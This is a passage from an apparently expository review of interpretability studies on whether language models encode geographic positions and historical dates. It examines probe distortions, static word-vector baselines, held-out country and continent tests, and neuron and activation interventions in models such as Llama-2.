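Gurnee and Tegmark ran a partial check by leaving whole types of place, such as natural features, out of the probe's training data and then testing the probe on them. For Llama-2-70B on the world dataset, the average proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probe mostly carried over to new types. With songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, although the predicted order of the works stayed largely correct. They suggest that the probe's offset carried over badly because the types are unevenly distributed over time. The predicted dates are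 therefore shifted along the timeline by an amount that depends on the probe's training data.

To test the effect of regional imbalance, researchers could give each African place four times the weight of a European one, or train the probe on equal numbers of places from each continent. If a region then moves toward its true position, the original sample caused part of the displacement. Reweighting may not remove the whole effect. *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (2022), a study of predictions from images, found that squared error carries an imbalance in the training values into the predictions, and proposed a loss that corrects for how common each value is. None of the map studies reports reweighting by region or uses such a loss.

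Godey and colleagues, Barenholtz, and jacob_drori all reused Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset. If their maps share a regional distortion, that agreement is weaker evidence about language models than if each study had compiled its own list of places.

### What a name refers to

A probe needs one correct position for each name, but many names have several. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) found that 17.1% of the 51,249 place names in its database referred to more than one place. In the United States, 55.6% of the names also belonged to another place within the country, compared with 9.3% in Brazil.

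If the dataset lists London, Ontario, as "London", the model will probably produce an activation appropriate to the British capital, and the prediction will be scored as wrong by nearly 6,000 kilometres. If the activation is instead a mixture, 90% British and 10% Canadian, an accurate linear probe will put London in the sea south of Ireland. Neither result means that the model has stored the wrong location for London.

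Researchers have tried several ways to make names clearer, most of which also give away part of the answer:

- Chen and colleagues joined each city to its administrative district, as in "London, Ontario". The district is itself a strong clue to the country.
- Gurnee and Tegmark kept the state or province in about a quarter of the names in the world dataset, but moved it to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probe doesn't read the activation at "Iowa", but the model has already processed the word.
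- jacob_drori removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't say which country they were in. This removes many ambiguous names, but also places the model knows badly, which could hide real distortions.
- Feuerstein and colleagues compared place names with full Wikipedia articles and report that the broader context improved accuracy. However, an article normally states where the place is.

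If the state and province names are more common in American place names than in others, the American part of the map has an advantage in regional comparisons that is unrelated to how well the model knows the country. Separately scoring the places with and without these additions would show how large the advantage is, but Gurnee and Tegmark don't report this.

They tested prompts that said a place was in the United States or New York City, but these made little difference. For the United States, this may be because they had already removed most duplicate county and city names, including many of the 31 Washington Counties, so little ambiguity remained. For static vectors, Barenholtz found that identifying the place raised the R² for latitude from 0.61 to 0.79, so ambiguity can make a probe less accurate.

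### What comes before the name

A model's activation for a name also depends on the text before it and on how the name is written. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probe scores dropped when they put random tokens before the names, and dropped less when they wrote the names in capitals. They suggest that capitals interfere with how the model assembles a name from its tokens. For newspaper headlines, scores improved when they added a full stop and read the activation there instead of at the last word.

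The model's weights are the same in all these tests, so a worse map after random tokens doesn't mean the model has learned worse geography. If random tokens reduce R² and researchers refit the probe, Lee and Chen's formula predicts that the map will also be more compressed, with a stronger pull toward the average.

Researchers could test directly for regression to the mean by adding more and more random text before the names, refitting the probe each time, and measuring how far each region moves. Displacement caused by noise should grow as R² falls and approach zero when extrapolated to an R² of 1. Any displacement left at that point would need another explanation. Gurnee and Tegmark published only the overall scores for their random-token prompts, not the slopes or regional errors needed for this test.

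## Whether the model holds a map or only country and century labels

A probe could supply the whole map, not just add small errors to it. If a model's activations recorded only which country each town is in, a probe trained on thousands of correct coordinates could learn where every country lies and plot each town there. The result would look like a world map. The evidence rules out the possibility that the activations contain country labels and no other information about position. It doesn't rule out nested labels, such as continent, country and province. For historical dates, the evidence for labels is weaker than it first appears.

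### How labels could become a map

Gurnee and Tegmark's version of the argument starts from their expectation that language models have a nearly independent feature for membership of each country:

1. For each country $c$, the activations have a direction $v_c$ of length 1. These directions are at right angles to one another, so no two countries are more alike than any other two.
2. A town's activation contains its own country's direction and no other information about position.
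3. The probe's training data include towns from every country, so the probe can learn a latitude $\varphi_c$ for each direction. Its weights are then $w = \sum_c \varphi_c v_c$.
4. Multiplying a new town's activation by $w$ gives $\varphi_c$, the average latitude of its country.

A model that holds only country labels has no record that France borders Spain. If you swapped the coordinates of France and Fiji in the probe's training data, the probe would learn the swapped locations as easily as the real ones.

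Steps 3 and 4 follow from how linear probes work, and the resulting map would score as well as Barenholtz's country-average rule, with an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. It is still unclear whether the directions for different countries are unrelated, and whether the activations contain any information about where a town lies within its country.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* makes the difference between labels and a map precise by defining a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. The values of a hierarchical feature are separate items, and the distance between them is measured along a tree. The values of a continuous feature fill an interval. On a map, Copenhagen is much closer to Malmö, the Swedish city across the bridge, than to Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. On a tree of countries, Copenhagen is equally far from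 both because both are in Sweden.

Two findings cast doubt on the idea that country directions are unrelated. Faisal and Anastasopoulos found that neighbouring countries tend to share the units that respond to them. Feuerstein and colleagues ranked places from west to east without a trained probe and without coordinates for the places between the starting examples. If country directions were unrelated, those places would come out in no particular order, but most pairs came out in the right order. Some of that success could come from places in the same countries as the starting examples.

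### Leaving out one country at a time

Training a probe without one country's places, as the 2023 study did, tests this argument. If the model's country directions are unrelated, the probe never learns where the missing country is, so it should place that country's towns near the centre of the map. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the same test with American states, New York boroughs and periods of time. The table gives the average proximity error for Llama-2-70B, where random guessing would score 0.5.

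| What they held out | Error when included | Error when held out |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| A US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| A New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| A century (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| A decade (songs, films and books) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| A year (headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Holding out a country more than doubled the probe's error but left it far below 0.5, the error expected from random guessing. Random guessing is too weak a baseline, though, because if the model held only country labels, the probe would place the missing country at the centre of the map. For countries near the centre, that would beat random guessing by a wide margin. Better evidence for a map is that the probe usually put the missing country on the correct side of the centre, which it couldn't do if the model's direction for that country had nothing in common with its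 directions for other countries.

Gurnee and Tegmark found that a probe trained without a country's places still puts them in the right direction from the centre of the map, but in the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned features of position, and acknowledge that a hierarchy of labels could also explain it. Suppose an activation contains one label for South America and another for Peru. A probe trained without Peru can still learn where South America is, so it will put Peruvian towns near the middle of the continent, which is also the right direction but the wrong position.

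In New York, the held-out error of 0.433 is close to chance, so the probe learned hardly anything about one borough from the other four. The probe did best on held-out periods of time, but that test is easier because a century has neighbours on both sides, and people who died in 1650 share much of their vocabulary with people who died in 1590 or 1710.

### What static word vectors can do

A high probe score can't show that a language model has learned more than word associations if a simple record of those associations scores as well. In 2021, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* compared BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings, on 3,527 cities. With linear probes, the average error was 3,077 kilometres for the larger BERT, 3,447 for Word2Vec and 4,498 for GPT-2. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec did best, at 2,612 kilometres. Probes trained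 on shuffled coordinates missed by about 7,000 to 8,000 kilometres, so the models did contain geographic information, enough to get roughly the right continent. But the newer models had little advantage over Word2Vec.

When jacob_drori published the globe decoded from Llama 3 in 2024, the reader gabrielrecc suspected that much simpler models would give something similar, because nearby place names have similar associations. Barenholtz tested the idea on the places and historical figures from the 2023 study. His simplest baseline averaged the static vectors of the words in each name. A stronger one used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a vector trained to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. These vectors distinguish London in England from London in Ontario, although no network processes the name.

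The table covers the places and people that have an entity vector, which are somewhat easier than the rest. The median error is for places.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
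| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Averaged word vectors score 0.50 to 0.59 on all the places with usable names. MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, an announcement from Barenholtz's laboratory, gives higher figures of 0.71 to 0.87, but these are from an earlier version of the study, which included an analysis of 272 cities that Barenholtz has since removed.

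The entity vectors match the R² of Llama-2-7B on year of death and of Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. But Pythia's median error is less than half theirs, so it must usually be closer and occasionally very far off, perhaps because it has to determine which place a name refers to. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the entity vectors'. Its activations are longer, but that doesn't explain its advantage, since cutting them to 300 numbers, the length of the static vectors, lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02.

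The entity vectors are also already matched to the correct places, and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Because of these advantages, Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed word associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair competitor to a language model.

The baseline can't show whether a model holds labels or a map, because static vectors could contain either. Karkada and colleagues' theory shows that word associations can vary smoothly with distance, and a map learned from those associations would still be a map. The order of places within a country is better evidence.

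### Order inside countries and centuries

To measure order within each country, Barenholtz subtracted the country's average from the true and predicted positions, then correlated what was left. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For historical figures, after subtracting each century's average, it was only 0.12. He concludes that language models do better than static vectors mostly because they put places in the right country and people in the right century.

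A low correlation inside groups doesn't necessarily favour labels, however. Any noisy map loses fine order before coarse order. Suppose a probe's predictions are pulled toward the average in the usual way and their remaining errors are random. If a share $s$ of the variation in the true values lies inside groups, the expected correlation inside groups is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{sR^2}{sR^2 + 1 - R^2}}$$

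For centuries, $s$ is only 0.004, because a century is a date rounded to the nearest hundred years and the dataset covers nearly 2,800 years. For countries, $s$ is 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude. Barenholtz doesn't report the expected values below, which are calculated from the published scores.

| | Latitude: expected / found | Longitude: expected / found | Year of death: expected / found |
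|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

The year-of-death results match what a continuous but noisy timeline would produce. Llama-2's typical error is 95 years, so even with such a timeline it could hardly have ordered people who died in the same century. The weak ordering within centuries is therefore not evidence that the model holds only century labels.

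For places, by contrast, every representation gets the order less right inside countries than its overall accuracy would lead you to expect, so the decoded maps lose detail there in particular. Estimated from the same figures, a degree of true latitude becomes about 0.88 degrees in Llama-2's predictions for the map as a whole, but at most about 0.6 degrees inside countries. A degree of longitude inside countries becomes at most about 0.45 degrees. You would expect this squeezing toward the middle of each country if much of the map came from country labels.

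Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for that place's true country, which raised Llama-2's R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93. The same step with centuries raised the R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. These gains are limited evidence that the model holds only country and century labels, because averaging over many items cancels random errors and would also improve the score of a noisy continuous map.

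### What is left after removing the labels

A more direct test is to remove the country labels from the activations and see whether any geographic information remains. Barenholtz gave each country its own column of ones and zeros, used these columns to predict the activations, and subtracted the predictions. The subtraction removed a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the activations for places, and no linear probe can recover country membership from the remainder. He then trained a new probe on that remainder.

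The new probe's R² was about 0.01, but it ordered places inside countries better than the original probe did. For Llama-2-7B, the correlations were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23. For Pythia-2.8B, they were 0.47 and 0.49.

These numbers are consistent because only 4% of the variation in latitude lies inside countries, so a correlation of 0.55 there accounts for just $0.55^2 \times 0.04 = 0.012$ of the total. Overall R² is therefore nearly the same whether a model represents position inside countries fairly well or not at all. The small share of variation inside countries also explains why the original probe did worse. Placing countries accurately reduces total error far more than ordering their towns does, so a probe trained to minimise total error will lose some of that order whenever the two conflict.

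Step 2 of the labels argument is therefore false for these models. Their activations contain information about where in a country a place lies, and the probe causes part of the squeezing within countries. That information could still consist of finer labels, such as states or provinces. Some place names include one, and a model that stored only state labels could order American places quite well. Removing state and province labels in the same way would test this.

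Word associations account for some of the remaining order. After Barenholtz also removed everything that static word vectors could predict, Llama-2's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing an equal amount of variation in random directions instead barely changed the correlations. This test can't measure how much of the rest depends on richer associations, such as those in the entity vectors.

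For historical figures, the correlation within centuries stayed at 0.13 after he removed the century labels, and fell to 0.03 after he removed the static part as well.

### Leaving out a whole continent or period

Leaving out one country is too easy a test if a model has nested labels, because the country's neighbours reveal its continent. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn. The table shows the median errors in degrees. When he held out random places instead, Llama-2-7B missed by 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude.

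| Continent held out | Llama-2-7B, latitude / longitude | GloVe, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5 / 16.9 | 24.7 / 32.9 |
| Americas | 26.6 / 152.5 | 19.1 / 141.9 |
| Asia | 6.5 / 70.3 | 12.0 / 76.9 |
| Europe | 34.4 / 23.6 | 37.8 / 38.7 |
| Oceania | 54.4 / 147.8 | 61.2 / 168.2 |

An error of 152 degrees would put Chicago at the longitude of western Pakistan. Over all five tests, Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than assigning every place the average position. The entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68.

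A probe that had learned nothing and always gave the average of its training places would also score below zero here, so a negative score doesn't mean that the activations were misleading. If the held-out continent makes up a share $p$ of the data, the average of the remaining places is $1/(1-p)$ times as far from that continent as the overall average is, which is 1.44 times as far for the Americas. But if the model had a map that a probe could extend to new regions, the probe should have scored much higher than one that always gives the average.

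Llama-2 did better with time periods. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five equal groups by year of death and held out each group in turn.

| Period held out | Llama-2-7B, median error |
|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 509 years |
| 1151 to 1385 | 133 years |
| 1386 to 1599 | 108 years |
| 1600 to 1814 | 97 years |
| 1815 to 2021 | 337 years |

The overall R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while every kind of static vector scored below zero. For the three middle periods, Llama-2's errors were close to 101 years, its error when the held-out people are chosen at random. The probe can therefore place an unseen period between its neighbours, which is hard to explain if each century has an unrelated label. But this doesn't require a full timeline, because a probe will also put people from the 1700s in between if they merely resemble those from the 1500s and the 1900s about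 equally. At the ends of the range, where the unseen period has neighbours on only one side, the errors were three to five times as large.

### A model that passes the test

A held-out region is a fair test of a model only if some model could place it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, provides a case where the right answer is known. He trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data identified each city only by a code, such as c_1234, and contained no coordinates or country names. A model trained on all seven types of question still formed a recognisable world map in its activations.

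Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. He trained a probe on 4,000 of the other cities and applied it to Atlantis. The probe placed the new cities fairly well after fine-tuning on angles and compass directions, but failed completely after fine-tuning on distances and perimeters. In general, errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning included distances.

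So a linear probe can place a region it was never trained on if the model represents that region the same way as the rest of the world. The models where the probe failed still had an accurate map of the original cities, but they represented Atlantis in a way the probe couldn't read. When a probe can't place a held-out continent, the model could therefore hold several regional maps that don't share a coordinate system. Atlantis is also an easier case than a real continent, because it lies between regions the probe was trained on.

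*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an accurate fine-scale map in one transformer. A linear readout of the model's features for Manhattan street intersections predicts their latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988. Country labels can't help with this, since all the intersections are in the same country. An untrained network of the same design scored about 0.5, so even a moderate score may not require learning. However, the held-out intersections were a random fifth, so most of them probably had neighbours in the training data.

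### A mesh with several layers

Gurnee and Tegmark suggest a structure between labels and a smooth map. They conjecture that the model has a "discretized hierarchical mesh", a set of reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and neighbourhoods. At each scale, the model represents a place as a mixture of the nearest points:

$$a = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{k} m_{\ell k}\, v_{\ell k}$$

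Here $\ell$ is the scale, $v_{\ell k}$ is the direction for reference point $k$ at that scale, and $m_{\ell k}$ is the weight of that direction for the place. A probe maps each direction to coordinates and adds those coordinates using the same weights.

For example, suppose the points at one scale are France, at 2° E, and Germany, at 10° E, and the activation for Strasbourg is 70% French and 30% German. The mixture puts the city at $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.4$° E. Its true longitude is 7.7° E, and finer scales can supply the remaining 3.3°. If the activation had to be entirely French or entirely German, it would be French, and Strasbourg would appear at 2° E. Nested labels are a special case of the mesh in which every place belongs to exactly one point at each scale.

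The mesh fits the results from held-out places. A probe without a country's own point can still use the coarser points that the country shares with its neighbours, so it gets the direction right, but a probe without a whole continent has almost nothing to use. The mesh also allows for the order that remains inside countries after the country labels are removed. But nested labels fit all these results equally well, and only mixed cases such as Strasbourg or Malmö can separate the two explanations. Gurnee and Tegmark offer the mesh as an untested conjecture, and they expect larger models to have more reference points and more scales.

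### Larger and newer models

The largest model in Barenholtz's comparison was Llama-2-7B, from 2023. He notes that the strongest claims about world models concern much larger models, which may contain more than coarse sorting. No one seems to have published a reply to his paper or repeated the comparison on a larger model. The closest available evidence is the country test in the 2023 study. Its held-out error was 0.170 for Llama-2-7B and 0.164 for Llama-2-70B, so ten times as many parameters made little difference within that family.

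Work on newer models addresses the question less directly. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on directions and distances between British electoral wards, where country labels don't help. The models were moderately accurate on multiple-choice questions but often gave inconsistent answers to opposite questions, such as whether one ward is east of another and whether it is west of it. Their answers would be consistent if they came from a single map. Probes trained on one region also worked on another for most of the models, though not for Mistral. But those probes identified the type of relation in a question, which a model can recognise from the wording without knowing where the wards are.

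Chu and colleagues reversed the task in their Los Angeles and London study, giving models a location and having them write a description of it. Before fine-tuning, two of the three models, which had up to 20 billion parameters, did worse than descriptions picked at random from the data. Models fine-tuned on coordinates written as text were best at recalling locations they had seen. In parts of the city left out of the training data, models did better when the location was given as a continuous code in which nearby places have similar values. Coordinates written as digits therefore seem to work partly as labels, which help a model recall a known location but are less useful for inferring what is nearby.

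Another test uses no place names, so the model can't rely on country labels attached to them. Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, describes an experiment in which a model classifies points across the globe as land or water from their latitude and longitude alone. Plotting the answers produces a world map, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was one of the better ones. The model must have learned how coordinates relate to continents. That doesn't show that its activation for "Lima" contains a position, because it could have learned to interpret coordinates separately from place names.

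### Which distortions point to labels

A model with only labels would make different errors from one with a continuous map, so the errors are evidence of which one a model has. The table compares the errors expected from country labels and from a continuous but imperfect map when the probe's training data include every country.

| Distortion | Country labels only | Continuous map |
|---|---|---|
| Towns squeezed toward the middle of their own country, more than the whole map is squeezed | Expected | Not expected |
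| Sudden jumps in position at borders | Expected | Not expected |
| Countries with few training examples pulled toward the centre of the map | Expected | Weaker |
| A country with many training examples shifted as a whole | Not expected | Possible |
| Stretching that continues smoothly across borders | Not expected | Possible |

The ridge penalty pulls countries with few training examples toward the centre. If a country has $n$ towns in the training data and its only relevant feature is a label of length 1, the probe places it at $n/(n+\lambda)$ of its true distance from the centre. With a penalty of $\lambda = 10$, a country with 10 towns moves halfway to the centre, while one with 1,000 towns moves about 1% of the way there.

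Under the same formula, labels can't explain the displacement of a well-sampled country. A probe can assign any position to a label, so with enough examples it will assign the correct average. If all the towns in such a country still appeared too far north, the activations would have to contain something that connects the country's position to those of other countries. Displacement is therefore stronger evidence for a map than accuracy is, but no study has measured it country by country with all countries in the training data.

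The distortion that researchers have measured, the squeezing together of places inside countries, supports the view that the model holds only labels, although a probe aimed at the order of places inside countries recovers more of that order. A pull toward famous places can look similar. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. When the unnamed city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even when the distances were to other cities in Turkey. The paper attributes this to the model's strong expectation of well-known cities, and reports that the model could tell fairly close cities apart if both were large. Errors of this kind would cluster around a country's largest city instead of its geographical middle.

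A model that held only period labels could appear to compress distant years, because the labels cover longer periods further back. Writers divide the recent past into decades and the distant past into eras such as antiquity and the Middle Ages. Barenholtz found that knowing only whether a person died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later gives an R² of 0.80, slightly more than Llama-2-7B achieves. If a model relied on such labels, people from each era would cluster around that era's average date, with gaps between eras. On a logarithmic timeline, the spacing would shrink steadily toward the past, without gaps.

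## Whether the model relies on the map it seems to contain

A distorted map can affect a language model's answers only if the model uses the map. Suppose a probe places Quito 500 kilometres too far north. If the model's later layers don't use the part of the activation that the probe reads, the error has no effect on what the model writes. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a high probe score doesn't prove that the model uses the map.

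Researchers have looked for signs that a model uses its map by changing its activations and watching its output, and by comparing decoded maps with the model's answers. The evidence for use is fairly good for dates but weaker for places, and no one seems to have shown that a model computes distances and directions from the position a probe decodes.

### Space and time neurons

Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron's input weights determine which direction in the activation it responds to, and its output weights determine which direction it adds to the activation. Gurnee and Tegmark searched the Llama-2 models for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. Some of these neurons tracked the true location or date of the items in the datasets, across every type of item. (The year-preferring neurons in the study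 of similarity ratings are different, since the researchers selected them for responding to the label "year".)

Nobody trained these neurons to predict coordinates, so Gurnee and Tegmark take them as very strong evidence that the model uses what the probe found. To check, they took one time neuron in Llama-2-7B, whose response to songs, films and books correlated with release date at 0.77. They gave the model a prompt saying that a famous work "was written in 19", so that the next token would complete the year. They set the neuron to a series of fixed values and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. For the song, the film and the book they tried, changing this one neuron could change the predicted decade. For comparison, they ran the same test on nine other neurons from the same layer.

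The neuron affects the dates the model writes, but the experiment doesn't show where it has this effect. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed its value on every token of the prompt, including the "19" just before the answer. The neuron could have favoured some digits over others at that last token, without changing any record the model has of when the work came out. Fixing it only on the work's title would show whether it changes such a record.

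They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places in the text where each change raised the loss the most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Neuron set to zero | Tokens that became harder to predict | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| First space neuron | Codes for tropical climates, temperatures | 2.11 |
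| Second space neuron | "Europe", as in "one of the oldest cities in Europe" | 1.97 |
| First time neuron | Titles of songs and albums, mostly from around 1990 | 2.25 |
| Second time neuron (the one in the date experiment) | Titles of songs and albums, digits of years | 1.08 |

A rise of 2.11 means the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its original value. These are the most extreme cases in a large body of text, so they don't show how much the neurons matter on average, but they do suggest what the space neurons are for. Predicting the climate code or the word "Europe" doesn't require a position in degrees. A neuron that responds to a continent label would help with "Europe" just as much as one that responds to longitude.

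### Pushing cities toward and away from their true positions

Chen and colleagues changed whole activations instead of single neurons in GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). For each city, they changed the activation in small steps, each calculated to move the probe's prediction closer to the city's true coordinates. They also took steps in the opposite direction, which made the prediction worse.

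In the first test, a separate classifier predicted each city's country from the last layer of GPT-Neo. Moving a city's activation toward its true coordinates improved the classifier's accuracy, moving it away reduced accuracy, and random changes had no effect. Pushing Tokyo's activation toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer.

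However, Chen and colleagues trained this classifier themselves, so it shows what information reaches the last layer but not what GPT-Neo does with it. Their second test used the model's own output. They gave GPT-Neo a sentence that began with a city and ended "is located in the country of", changed the city's activation at layer 12, and checked which word it predicted next.

| After 80 steps | Change in accuracy | Change in top-five accuracy |
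|---|---|---|
| Toward the true coordinates | +0.0018 | +0.0035 |
| Away from the true coordinates | −0.50 | −0.70 |

Moving away from the true coordinates reduced both measures almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that moving toward them helped so little because the model was already close to its best possible performance. But if accuracy fell by 0.50 to near zero, the model must have been getting about half the countries wrong to begin with. If it worked out a city's country from the position the probe decodes, correcting that position should have fixed more than two answers in a thousand.

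The pushes are also unequal in size. For example, if each step toward the target reduces a linear probe's squared error by 5%, less than 2% of the error is left after 80 steps, and further steps barely change the activation. If each step away increases the error by 5%, the error is about 50 times as large after 80 steps. An activation that far from normal could disrupt the model's answer whether or not the model uses latitude. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison with random changes for the classifier but not for the next-word test.

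Even the shift from Asia to South America doesn't require a map. If a model has only country labels, moving an activation along the probe's latitude or longitude direction strengthens the labels of countries that lie that way and weakens the labels of those that lie the other way. Pushing Tokyo's activation toward Buenos Aires would then favour Argentina over Japan.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* raises a related objection. Chen and colleagues moved the activations closer to real geography but didn't compare this with moving them closer to patterns in the text, such as which place names occur together. If moving them closer to the text patterns helped more, the model would be relying on word patterns that resemble geography. The comparison would work best where the text patterns and real geography differ. For example,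 "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra.

### Sparse features for regions

Another approach is to look for the geographical units a model might use, without assuming they are latitude and longitude. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, gave Mistral-7B the names of about 20,000 places in the United Kingdom, Italy and four north-eastern US states. For each entry in the activation, they measured whether neighbouring places had similar values using Moran's I, which is close to 1 when neighbours are very similar and close to 0 when values are scattered at random. In the three layers they examined, 15% of the entries scored at least 0.3.

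Many of these entries responded to several unrelated areas. To separate the areas, De Sabbata and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Of its 32,768 features, 99.53% were zero for every place in the data, which leaves about 154 that responded to at least one place. Of these, 67, or more than two fifths, had a clear spatial pattern.

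One feature was high throughout southern Italy and low in the rest of the country, although the prompts named only each town's province. This looks more like a regional label than a coordinate, since a coordinate would change gradually. Some of the original entries changed gradually from north to south, so the model may contain both. Some of the spatial pattern also comes from the prompts, because the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt and towns in the same province shared the province's name.

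They didn't change any of these features to see how the model's output would change. In a follow-up, *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026), De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues describe evidence from probes and sparse autoencoders as only preliminary, and use activation patching to test cause and effect. They gave Gemma 2 2B sentences that placed a British town a stated distance, such as "two hundred miles", "from the city of", then replaced some of the activations with those from a sentence that placed the same town "near the city of". The replacement had the most effect in the early layers, at the end of the number, and the effect was generally larger for longer distances. This shows where the model processes the stated distance, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the town's own position, which was the same in both sentences.

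### Maps drawn from a model's answers

If a model relies on an internal map, errors in the map should also appear in its answers. But attempts to draw maps from models' answers show that the answers can be wrong for other reasons.

In the land-or-water maps that Willison describes, the colour of each point shows the relative probabilities that the model gives to land and water. Small models produce large, smooth blobs of land instead of dots around well-known cities, which suggests that they generalise between nearby coordinates. A version of one Qwen model with further training for programming produced a much worse map than the general version. It may have lost geographical knowledge, or it may just have become worse at answering this kind of question.

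You could test whether these maps and the decoded ones depend on the same internal map by comparing their errors. For example, if the decoded positions of Australian towns spread over too large an area and the land-or-water map also makes Australia too large, a shared source becomes more likely.

Decoupes and Guille gave models the names of French towns and asked for their coordinates. They then drew an outline of France by joining the stated positions of the towns near the border, in order around the country. Mistral-Small-24B's outline was much closer to the real one than Mistral-7B's. The largest distortions in Mistral-7B's outline came from missing minus signs on western longitudes, so they don't necessarily mean that the model's internal map of France was badly distorted.

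Brest, at the western tip of Brittany, is at about 4.5° W, or −4.5 in decimal form. Dropping the minus sign moves Brest about 660 kilometres east, to near Troyes in Champagne. A town at 0.5° W moves only about 70 kilometres. The error grows steadily with distance west of Greenwich, and towns to the east don't move. An error in the model's map itself is unlikely to follow the numbering of longitude so closely. You could check by asking the model whether Brest is east or west of Paris. If it has only lost the minus sign, its answer should still be west.

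The software that extracts coordinates from a model's answers can introduce another distortion. Decoupes and Guille noticed that models with 7 billion parameters or fewer sometimes wrote unusual characters, which made the software drop everything after the whole degree. For a French latitude, this always moves the town south, by up to 111 kilometres and by about 55 on average. If enough answers were affected, the whole country would appear to have shifted.

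Probes avoid these problems because they don't depend on how a model writes its answer. Decoupes and Guille trained probes partly because most of the smallest models couldn't follow the instructions well enough to give usable coordinates. But they report the probes' errors as distances, so readers can't tell in which direction each town was misplaced.

### Regional gaps in route reconstruction

Regional differences in how well models reconstruct routes also seem at first to match the decoded maps. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* asked models to fill in a hidden part of a recorded journey. A score of 100% means the reconstructed and real routes stay within 10 metres of each other. GPT-4.1 scored 33.1% in Africa and 67.4% in North America.

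These scores are weak evidence that poor maps cause poor routes. The test set contained only two journeys from Africa, one in Kenya and one in Tanzania. It had only three from South Asia, all hikes in Bhutan, and GPT-4.1 scored 81.1% on them, its best result for any region. The mix of activities also differed between regions. Most journeys in Oceania were hikes, and models generally scored lower on hikes than on drives.

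The task also requires little knowledge of where places are. The prompt gave the coordinates of both ends of the gap and a description of the local roads, including how they connected and which way they ran. An internal map that is wrong by hundreds of kilometres would make little difference, because the model can follow a road using the coordinates in the prompt without knowing where Kenya is. Variation in the road data, or in how closely travellers kept to the roads, could produce the same difference between regions.

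### Moving a place and asking about its neighbours

A better test would move one place on the decoded map and ask the model several questions about it. Let $a$ be the place's activation, written as a row of numbers, $\hat{W}$ the probe's weights, and $\Delta$ the intended change in latitude and longitude. The smallest change to the activation that moves the decoded position by exactly $\Delta$ is

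$$a' = a + \Delta\,(\hat{W}^{T}\hat{W})^{-1}\hat{W}^{T}$$

Suppose you move Madrid 10 degrees east, into the sea between Menorca and Sardinia. If the model uses this position to answer questions, its answers should change together.

| Question about Madrid | Normal answer | Answer after the move |
|---|---|---|
| How far is Lisbon? | About 500 km | About 1,340 km |
| How far is Rome? | About 1,360 km | About 540 km |
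| In which direction is Barcelona? | Roughly east | Roughly west |
| Is Lisbon or Rome closer? | Lisbon | Rome |

Madrid's population should stay the same, and an equally large change in a random direction should have much less effect. Changing country labels alone might change the country that the model names, but there would be no reason to expect the right new distances to all the other cities.

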